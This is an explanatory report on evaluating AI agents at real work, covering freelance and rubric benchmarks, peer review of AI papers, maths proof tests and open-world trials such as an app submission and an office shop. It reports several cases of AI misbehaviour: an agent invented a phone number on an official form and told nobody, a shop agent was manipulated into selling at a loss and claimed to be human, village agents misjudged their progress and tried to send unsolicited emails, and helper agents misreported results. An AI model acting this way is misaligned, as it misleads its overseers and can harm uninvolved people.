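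The scaffolds put models at a disadvantage on the freelance projects. On GDPval, models worked with web search and tools for running code, or in the developer's own app, which suits office documents. On the Remote Labor Index, they worked on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, so they had to use free substitutes. Brand and Burnham add that one early setup pushed agents to make videos with Google's Veo, which garbled written text, so every agent that used it produced videos with the same fault. They suspected that such problems had made the first scores too low. But after the team improved the software and extended the time limit, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

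The standard of acceptance had a smaller effect. Both tests count a tie as a success, but GDPval averages individual verdicts, whereas the Remote Labor Index uses the majority verdict of three graders. If each grader independently had a 20% chance of accepting a piece of work, the average would be 20%, but a majority would accept it only 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² − 2 × 0.2³). To pass the index, work must be acceptable to a client and at least match the professional's, so a usable but weaker design fails, just as a usable but weaker report loses on GDPval.

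Graders may also have looked for different things. The Remote Labor Index tells them to judge the work as a reasonable client would. Brand and Burnham could not establish how either test keeps experts from judging by superficial qualities. This is a concern for GDPval, where Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance. A grader who spends an hour on an attractive slide deck might miss an error in its numbers that a client would discover later, after relying on them.

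### When experts write the rubric and a model applies it

A developer can't easily organise 1,980 expert comparisons for every new model. APEX-Agents and JobBench need experts only at the start, to write the tasks and a rubric for each. A model judge then marks the work.

APEX-Agents, made by the data company Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, which take an expert about two hours each. In one, the agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The files it needs are mixed in with material about another client and about privacy laws outside Europe. About 90% of the tasks require a written answer, which the judge checks against the facts in the rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%. Mercor had used language models to help make the tasks harder, so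 this score doesn't mean that an agent could do 30% of a lawyer's work in an ordinary week.

Li and colleagues based JobBench's tasks on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers said which of their duties they would like to hand over. They object that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index select work by its economic value and so measure how well AI can replace people. Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against source documents, so one JobBench task is to compare several years of water-quality data with official limits. In GDPval, a reporter's task is to edit a story from sources that someone has already gathered. Kan and colleagues have the opposite objection to GDPval. They argue that a test of the most advanced models should cover the fields where such models will matter most, such as chip design, and can leave out government and real estate. A company that knows which tasks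 it wants done can ignore this dispute and check whether a test contains them.

JobBench has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, with an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria per task. Related criteria form a chain, and the agent earns the chain's points only if it meets every one. If chain r carries the weight w_r, and z_r is 1 when the whole chain passes and 0 otherwise, the score on a task is

s = Σ w_r z_r / Σ w_r

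A chain about the water data might require the right limit, the right year and the right list of affected towns. An agent that names the correct towns for the wrong reason gets no credit. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion, it completes a chain of five only 59% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score on the harder half of the tasks in May 2026, at 45.9%. Because one missed criterion fails the whole chain, this score does not mean that more than half of its statements were wrong.

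GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval but 38.9% on the harder half of JobBench. The files in JobBench are messier and sometimes contradict each other. On its easier half, where the tasks don't need online research and the files have fewer of these problems, scores were 26 to 31 points higher. The two percentages also measure different things. GDPval compares the model's work with a person's, which may contain mistakes too, while JobBench checks it against a list. A score of 38.9% would be alarming if professionals in the field scored 95% on the same list, but much less so if they scored 50%.

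A rubric shows which step went wrong, applies the same criteria to every model, and is cheap to use. Li and colleagues cut the cost of marking a full run from about $40 to $2 by switching to a cheaper model judge, and the scores changed by no more than 0.7 points. This shows that the two judges applied the rubric in the same way, but both could still differ from an expert. Brand and Burnham consider a model judge reasonable for APEX-Agents because its criteria are mostly plain facts.

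The main thing a rubric misses is whatever its author didn't think of. An expert comparing two reports can object to a misleading chart or a tactless sentence without being told to look for it. JobBench also dropped any task on which its trial agents collectively failed at least 10% of the rubric. This was meant to remove faulty criteria, but it also removed sound tasks that no trial agent could complete, which would have been the best evidence of what models still can't do.

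Model judges do much worse when they have to make the overall decision themselves. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of the older models' work as people did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33% for people. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, and the attractive picture came from an image generator. A judge had to open the 3D model in design software to catch this, and AI judges still handle such software badly. The judge ranked the models roughly correctly, so it could help developers track their own progress. But a client who trusted its acceptance rates would have expected two to three times as much usable work as GPT-5.5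 or Opus 4.8 delivered.

### One brief and one delivery

Brand and Burnham's main criticism applies to GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. The model gets one set of instructions, works alone, and hands in one result. Nobody answers its questions, changes the request halfway through or comments on a draft. The tasks also lack the context of a wider business, such as its policies, strategy and confidential data. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, while the other two supply only what the task requires. The missing context is less artificial for freelance projects, since a freelancer usually knows little about the client's company. However, the Remote Labor Index excludes any project that needed direct contact with the client.

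To test part of this objection, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI cut the GDPval instructions to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A colleague would probably have asked for it. A separate benchmark, Scale Labs' HiL-Bench, tests whether agents notice that information is missing and ask a useful question. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% on it in October 2026, well behind the leader's 79.7%, although it had nearly tied for first on the Remote Labor Index.

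Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would not mean models could take over whole jobs. They expect professionals to spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. This seems the most reasonable reading of GDPval's 83%, which suggests that the model can often write the report once someone has decided which report to write and collected the material.

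Epoch AI has since tried to include more of the surrounding work by testing models on its own. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded an earlier experiment in which their colleague Anson Ho tried to automate his job. They gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and held the results to the standards they expect of people. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test covered six models and 11 tasks. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubric.

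A month later, Hong (2026) reported on the next generation of models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models tested, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee. Unacceptable work can still earn a respectable rubric score, because when a draft has two-thirds of what it needs, a colleague still has to find and supply the rest. Tasks from one research organisation are a narrow sample, but Epoch's staff know what finished work there has to contain, while an outside grader can only infer it from the brief.

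## Can researchers judge a model as they judge one another?

Mathematicians and scientists have long judged each other's work without an answer key, by marking proofs and refereeing papers, and some now judge models the same way. An early case was the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Contestants write full proofs, so markers have to follow the argument rather than just check the final answer.

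Olympiad officials marked the solutions of Google's Gemini Deep Think by the same criteria as students' solutions. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the model solved five problems perfectly and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind was among the first developers whose results the officials certified. OpenAI also announced a gold-medal score, but the official judges had not marked its proofs, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. The software developer Simon Willison also concluded that Google had taken part officially and OpenAI had not. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that three former medallists had marked each proof independently and agreed on the scores.

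The choice of markers mattered because OpenAI's score of 35 was the lowest that earned gold. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind pointed out that losing one point would have meant silver. A company that picks its own markers may well get a fair score, but outsiders have to trust that the markers didn't award a point it hadn't earned.

Official marking made Google's result more credible but not more surprising. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that an earlier version of Deep Think had already solved a "medium-hard" problem from the American olympiad that May. The one problem it failed in July was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

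### Blind review of papers written by AI

An Olympiad marker knows what a correct proof has to contain, but a referee must also decide whether a research paper is new and worth reading. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI systems whose developers submitted the systems' papers for peer review.

Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers and authors did not know each other's names. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. People helped prepare Zochi's manuscript and answer its reviewers.

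In blind review, reviewers don't know that a model wrote a paper, so they can't hold that against it. But Kirgis and colleagues consider an acceptance weak evidence of research ability. AI systems can produce papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, which makes its result easier to interpret.

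Reviewers also disagree a great deal about papers by people. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. That is a lot of disagreement, because conferences like this reject most papers. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, the second committee rejects about half of the papers that the first accepted. If both committees chose at random, they would disagree on 37 or 38.

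Much of this randomness would average out if a developer submitted a few hundred papers and reported every decision. But that would be a poor use of reviewers, who already have too many papers and often know little about the subjects they are assigned. NeurIPS does not ask them to check every line, so even a fair review can miss a false result.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a third method, which they call shadow evaluation. An agent gets the research question of a paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper, who have spent months on the same question, then review what the agent produces.

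They chose two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first is about "personas", which are stable patterns in how a language model behaves. The agent had to find out whether it could split a persona into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as patient records, after seeing some labelled examples. TabPFN becomes less accurate without warning when new data differ from those examples. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly.

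Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for running experiments, its own computer and access to the web. It could ask a second agent to review its drafts against the NeurIPS form and send them to three outside AI reviewing tools. The agents originally had five days, but the team added a sixth when both agents submitted papers that they themselves rated below the acceptance standard. The team also fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help with the research.

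The authors of the original papers rejected both results.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected to the central argument of the TabPFN paper, in which the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could. The agent then proposed an alarm that ignored the model's internals. The alarm did fairly well on artificial changes to the data but much worse on real ones, where it scored 0.60 on a scale where guessing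 scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1.

The engineering went far better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Both reviewers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early approaches. The trouble came afterwards, and Kirgis and colleagues sort it into five kinds of failure:

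- The agents had poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish. They rejected promising ideas after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- They responded to criticism without much creativity. In some 15 rounds of review, the reviewing agent never once recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly answered by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
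- They did not go back and start again. The TabPFN agent had discarded six approaches within 14 hours, and after that it never changed direction.
- They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection from its own reviewer.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

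The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented findings to make a paper more attractive. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

The reviewing agent raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. This doesn't show that a model could replace them, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. To find out whether AI reviewers can recognise good research, someone would have to give them a mix of good and bad papers.

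### A second model and the limits of the study

Some of the failures could have come from OpenClaw, where a fault forced the TabPFN agent to restart 14 times and lose part of its working memory each time. The team therefore repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for that model. The new agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It did find a real dataset with the kind of change the alarm was meant to detect, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial datasets.

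Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and Kirgis and colleagues list several other limits. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The task also required a paper, so an agent that found nothing could not report that and stop. Some members of the core team have argued publicly that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design and the interpretation of its results. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they would like to include "adversarial collaborators", people who hold the opposing view, in future.

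The reviewers were not independent of the study either. Africa and Nguyen co-wrote it, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, also co-wrote the original TabPFN paper. Such bias would matter most for a borderline paper, and these papers were far below borderline. The lack of a human comparison seems more serious. The original authors had months and much more computing power, and nobody gave an equally well-read researcher, new to the question, six days to answer it. Such a researcher would probably have written a paper of the right length, but it might also have been weak.

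The study also covers only models from the summer of 2026. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. They planned to repeat the work on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

They also cite a similar study in the natural sciences by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who had AI systems write full research papers and asked experts to compare these with published originals. The experts had not written the originals, so had less reason to favour them. However, using published work increases the risk of contamination.

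### First Proof

Mathematics makes this kind of assessment easier, because referees can usually agree on whether a proof is right. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, collects problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but not yet published. In February 2026, it released a first batch of ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them. But the organisers found some of the answers "nearly impossible to vet", according to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much a person had helped the model.

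For the second batch, the organisers ran four systems themselves, giving them 24 hours to solve ten problems without human input (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They gave the 39 solutions animal names to hide which system had written them. Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions as they would for a journal, with two or three referees per solution. Referees could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

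At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, where a pass meant no more than minor revisions. The referees noticed that the proofs tended to be meticulous on routine steps and cursory on the hardest ones, and sometimes cited papers that did not contain the result they were cited for. An automatic comparison with a known answer would not have revealed these flaws.

The contributors also recorded in advance what was new in their own proofs and how long the proofs had taken them. Larry Guth of MIT had spent about two weeks, working a third of the time, on a geometry problem on which no system made substantial progress. Another problem, about random processes, had taken three specialists four to five weeks, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Two problems are weak evidence, but they suggest that human working time may be a poor guide to how hard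 a problem will be for a model.

Richard Schwartz of Brown University gave the most useful statement for judging originality. He had asked for a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands. The theorem had been open for almost 50 years before he recently proved it. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. Several solutions reused his terminology and labels without citing him, which the organisers said they would have flagged as plagiarism in a person's work.

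The third batch followed in October 2026, with proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems. Referees scored their solutions separately for correctness, exposition and attribution. Wrong answers now lost points, so a system could do better by leaving a problem blank. The best result again came from ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold that calls several companies' models many times. The costs and results below come from First Proof (2026), which reports that each system improved by two problems since June.

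| System | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 correct, $3,200 | 9 correct, $1,888 |
| OpenAI's best public model alone | 5 correct, $117 | 7 correct, $36 |

The problems were new each time, so part of the improvement could be luck in the choice of problems. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra in October but cost about 50 times as much, so a mathematician might prefer GPT-6 Astra. The system built on Kimi K3, whose weights are public, made major errors in every solution it submitted.

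The models still fell short of a good colleague in citation and exposition, which were scored separately. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average scores for exposition. Poor exposition matters more to a mathematician who wants to build on a proof, and so has to understand it, than to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

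### What a computer-checked proof settles

First Proof needed about 30 specialists for each of its last two batches and will need them again for the next. A proof assistant can take over part of their work. In Lean, the most widely used one for this purpose, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. People can therefore know that the theorem is true without trusting the model that wrote the proof or understanding the argument.

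*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this principle. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 of the unsolved problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularized. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. A separate checker confirms that the model proved exactly the given statement, used only Lean's three standard axioms and did not redefine any terms. Without these checks, a model could pass by proving a similar but easier theorem, or by changing a definition so that the original became trivially true.

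People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. In Lean, for example, dividing the whole number 1 by the whole number 2 gives 0, so a careless statement about fractions can turn into a different problem. Bloom reviewed the statements that his team had translated with AI. Checking a statement takes much less work than refereeing a proof, because the statement may be a few lines long while the proof can be enormous. An OpenAI model's disproof of a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points ran to 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the 18-page version could cite.

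A model may therefore find a correct argument and still fail because it has not produced a formal version. When Epoch AI tested five models with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the others solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

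That difference is the reason for having a fixed list. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Tao added that they often don't disclose the cost or how much people helped, and that it may be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Without this information, a checked proof still establishes the theorem, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model will do on the next problem.

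### The results of October 2026

OpenAI answered some of these complaints on 6 October 2026, when it published several hundred new mathematical results from an internal model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says it had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that the model had tried. Of those results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The model therefore fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it tried.

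Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

They very roughly estimated the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. A month earlier, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents on one problem, the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. If the failed attempts in October cost as much as the successful ones, the full cost per result was about 11 times higher than the estimate, which is still low for a research paper. It is less clear how much people contributed, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

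The October results are weak evidence that a model has a mathematician's other skills, such as choosing good problems, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in models. But for a user who only needs theorems proved, they are stronger evidence of expertise than any exam score, because no person had solved the problems before.

### Importance, credit and originality

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it can't measure how important the theorem is. OpenAI's results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, but AI models produced that ranking. Leech and colleagues also judge at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. This is an expert judgement, and other experts may disagree.

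Epoch AI has tried to decide in advance how important each problem is in FrontierMath: Open Problems, its collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. *About FrontierMath* explains that mathematicians sort the problems into four tiers. A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have tried and failed to solve it. A "breakthrough" is a result that the typical mathematician would want to hear about even if it were in a field far from their own.

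According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first AI solution in March 2026, to a problem in the lowest tier. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. Epoch AI says in its guide that downgrading a problem after someone has solved it would be disappointing. The solution may have shown that the problem was easier than it had looked, or people may think less of a problem once a machine has solved it. First Proof records the difficulty beforehand, which gives some protection against the second possibility.

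Writing the programs that check these solutions takes judgement too. Most of them test whether an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, has the properties the problem requires. They cannot confirm that no such object exists, so Epoch AI expects between 10% and 40% of the problems to be unsolvable in the required form. In July it dropped two more problems because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. A Lean benchmark avoids both difficulties, since a model can prove that the object does not exist and the same kernel checks every proof.

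No program can decide who deserves the credit for a solution. In August 2026 a team solved a long-standing problem about a symmetrical structure called the Mathieu group M23, with help from AI. One member said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first marked the problem as solved by people, according to its *FrontierMath* change log. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve alone. A company should count those cases if it plans to give the model to its own researchers, but not if it wants to know what the model can do unsupervised.

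Originality is the hardest of these to assess, because a new proof can consist entirely of existing ideas. In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small, overlooked change to an existing method can solve a famous problem, and that experts may need time to tell whether a proof contains a significant new idea.

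The October results show why this takes a specialist. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first impressions within days of the release. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks, which replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a different branch of mathematics. The model had used it to solve two problems that Sauer thought could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. By Epoch AI's description, the model was still applying a known technique. But Sauer also remarked that mathematicians are often said to reuse the same few tricks, and by that standard the model was working as they do.

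These were quick reactions from people who chose to write in, and opinions may change as mathematicians study the proofs and learn which ones they can use. The reactions also concern only one part of research. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, and say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether a model can do this. People chose the questions in First Proof, the Erdős benchmark and the shadow evaluations.

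## What do long trials in real workplaces add?

Referees judge a finished paper or proof. Employers also need to know how someone behaves over weeks of ordinary work, so they often put new staff on probation. Trainee doctors work under supervision for the same reason, and Utah planned a narrow version of such supervision for AI prescription renewals. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is the open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues promote, which involve real customers, official forms and long waits.

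### What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor and colleagues separate open-world evaluations from benchmarks along five dimensions. The last column applies them to their own first experiment, the iPhone app.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation | The app experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sealed-off test environment | Live users, services or platforms | Apple's App Store |
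| Length | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks | Ten days, mostly waiting |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few | One |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Allowed when an obstacle has little to do with the ability under test | Five times |
| Method of judgement | An average score over many runs | Close reading of what the agent did | Logs of its actions, reasoning and screenshots |

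An evaluation can qualify without meeting all five criteria. In Claude Plays Pokémon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet played a children's video game on a live stream and spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of it. Most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours. The game was a closed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues include the evaluation because it was one long task that people judged by watching.

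They also place open-world evaluations at the end of a scale with five levels:

1. Single questions with a set answer, such as MMLU.
2. Open-ended chat, usually over one exchange or a few.
3. Agent benchmarks that record only whether the agent completed the task, such as SWE-bench.
4. Agent benchmarks whose evaluators also study the logs, such as METR's time-horizon tests.
5. Open-world evaluations.

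The higher levels take more labour and give less standardised results. The same tasks can belong to different levels depending on who grades the work. GDPval is close to the top when professionals do the grading, but GDPval-AA, which a model grades, is at about the third level.

Open-world evaluation differs from probation in why people intervene. A doctor who supervises a trainee wants to see how the trainee performs on a normal day, and steps in to protect patients. Kapoor and colleagues want to find the most an agent can do, so they step in to remove obstacles. An agent that succeeds under these conditions shows that the task is possible for it, which is less than an employee shows by completing six months of probation.

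### Publishing an app

The app experiment was the first from CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project of 17 researchers from universities, government, nonprofits and industry. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether an agent could handle the bureaucracy of publishing software, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance questionnaires and a review by Apple's staff.

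The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold, with its own Mac, email address and developer accounts. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 of model use. The team then did two practice runs, stopping before submission to avoid adding test apps to Apple's queue.

In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a simple breathing exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. That work cost $25. Apple took ten days to approve the app, and the agent checked for a reply every five minutes. Those checks made up nearly all of the total bill of about $1,000. Partway through, without being told to save money, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its memory files. The running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

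Kapoor and colleagues count two errors. The agent forgot where it had stored its login details for the developer account and asked for help, then found a saved access key and continued. Later, when Apple's form asked for a phone number, it made one up and told nobody. The team checked on the agent once a day but discovered the false number only when they went through the logs. Their instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent the number, because they had told it about the test and warned that they would count unnecessary requests for help.

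An employer would probably forgive a new employee for misplacing a password, but would worry about one who made up details on an official form to avoid bothering the boss. A pass-or-fail score would have recorded neither error, since Apple approved the app. Apple also approved it with a sound switch that does nothing and a badly formatted screenshot, so publication is weak evidence of quality. Because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the trial didn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

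A single success is also weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. An agent that succeeds only once in 20 attempts on average could still pass a single trial. Such an agent would be nearly useless to a company publishing its own app, but a spammer could still use it, because at $25 per submission each published app would cost about $500, plus the cost of checking for replies. The result was therefore enough to justify a warning, and the team notified Apple's product security staff four weeks before publishing it. In the same project's later shadow evaluations of AI research, the agents failed.

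### A shop with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, began an experiment called Project Vend. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic, the shop was a little refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to manage the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

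Claudius lost money, and Anthropic reports that mischievous employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a heavy loss. It also reports that Claudius at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Unlike simulated patients, these customers had a good reason to mislead the model, because doing so got them cheaper goods. A test designer can write a haggling customer into a simulation, but only with tricks the designer has already thought of.

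For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, opened more locations and put Claudius under an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder. The shop now reported a profit every week. But Wall Street Journal staff still manipulated Claudius into giving its products away. An owner who looked only at the weekly profit would have missed this weakness until a dishonest customer found it.

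It is unclear what made the shop profitable. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the model, the instructions, the tools and the roles all changed together. The better results may have come more from the new management structure than from the new model, and a company choosing between models would need to know which mattered more.

An agent's results are easier to judge in a simulation. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which Princeton researchers have agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Most of the models went broke, and a simple set of rules with no AI did better than nearly all of them. This comparison is possible because the researchers can restart the same company for each run. Anthropic can't repeat the same weeks with the same customers, so it is hard to say whether Claudius's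 profit was good or whether a fixed price list would have earned more.

Andon Labs has since given an agent called Luna, also based on Claude, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. Luna has to make a profit, choose the products, design the brand and hire human employees. This is closer to a real manager's job than anything in the office shop, but mistakes are also more serious, because they may hurt people who depend on the wages.

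### The AI Village

Project Vend gave one agent a defined business to run. In the AI Village, which AI Digest has run since April 2025, several agents pursue much looser goals, such as raising money for charity, organising an in-person event or finding newsletter subscribers. Each agent has its own computer, and they all share a group chat. The Village costs about $50,000 a year.

Kapoor and colleagues report that the agents of 2025 often made things up, misjudged how well they were doing and got stuck in unproductive loops. They also struggled with basic tasks that required clicking through ordinary software. Models from late 2025 did noticeably better. A trial lasting more than a year can show such progress under roughly similar conditions, although the goals in this one changed along the way. Shoshannah Tekofsky of AI Digest is one of Kapoor's co-authors, so the assessment is not independent.

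The agents also tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Unlike in a closed test, these could have reached people who had never agreed to take part in an experiment, so the harm from a realistic trial can fall on people other than the experimenters. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent monitor the first and flag odd behaviour as it happens. This would restore the supervision that supervised practice requires, provided that the second agent detects the first one's mistakes.

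### Anson Ho's three tasks

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had the advantage of testing AI on a familiar job. In February 2026, Ho picked three tasks that Epoch's staff had already done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each one, and judged whether the results were good enough to use. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports the results and Ho's forecasts.

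| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from survey data | Readable, but with so many small faults that Ho would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
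| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the article, and Ho made about 40 comments on it over two rounds, as colleagues would for a human author. The model added the missing graphs and links, but new faults appeared in the revisions. A test that allowed only one submission would not have revealed them.

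The dullest task, publishing an article, went worst. It takes Ho about two hours of copying and formatting. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy the whole text at once, so it read the article one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, did better until it reached the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers. It didn't click the button, but an employer would want to know about the near miss.

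Ho based part of the forecast for this task on METR's finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by sight. A five-hour horizon would shrink to between 3 and 7.5 minutes. With about two doublings a year, it would take 2 to 2.75 years to reach the two hours that Ho's forecast requires, which would be between early and late 2028. Ho's own guess is mid-2028.

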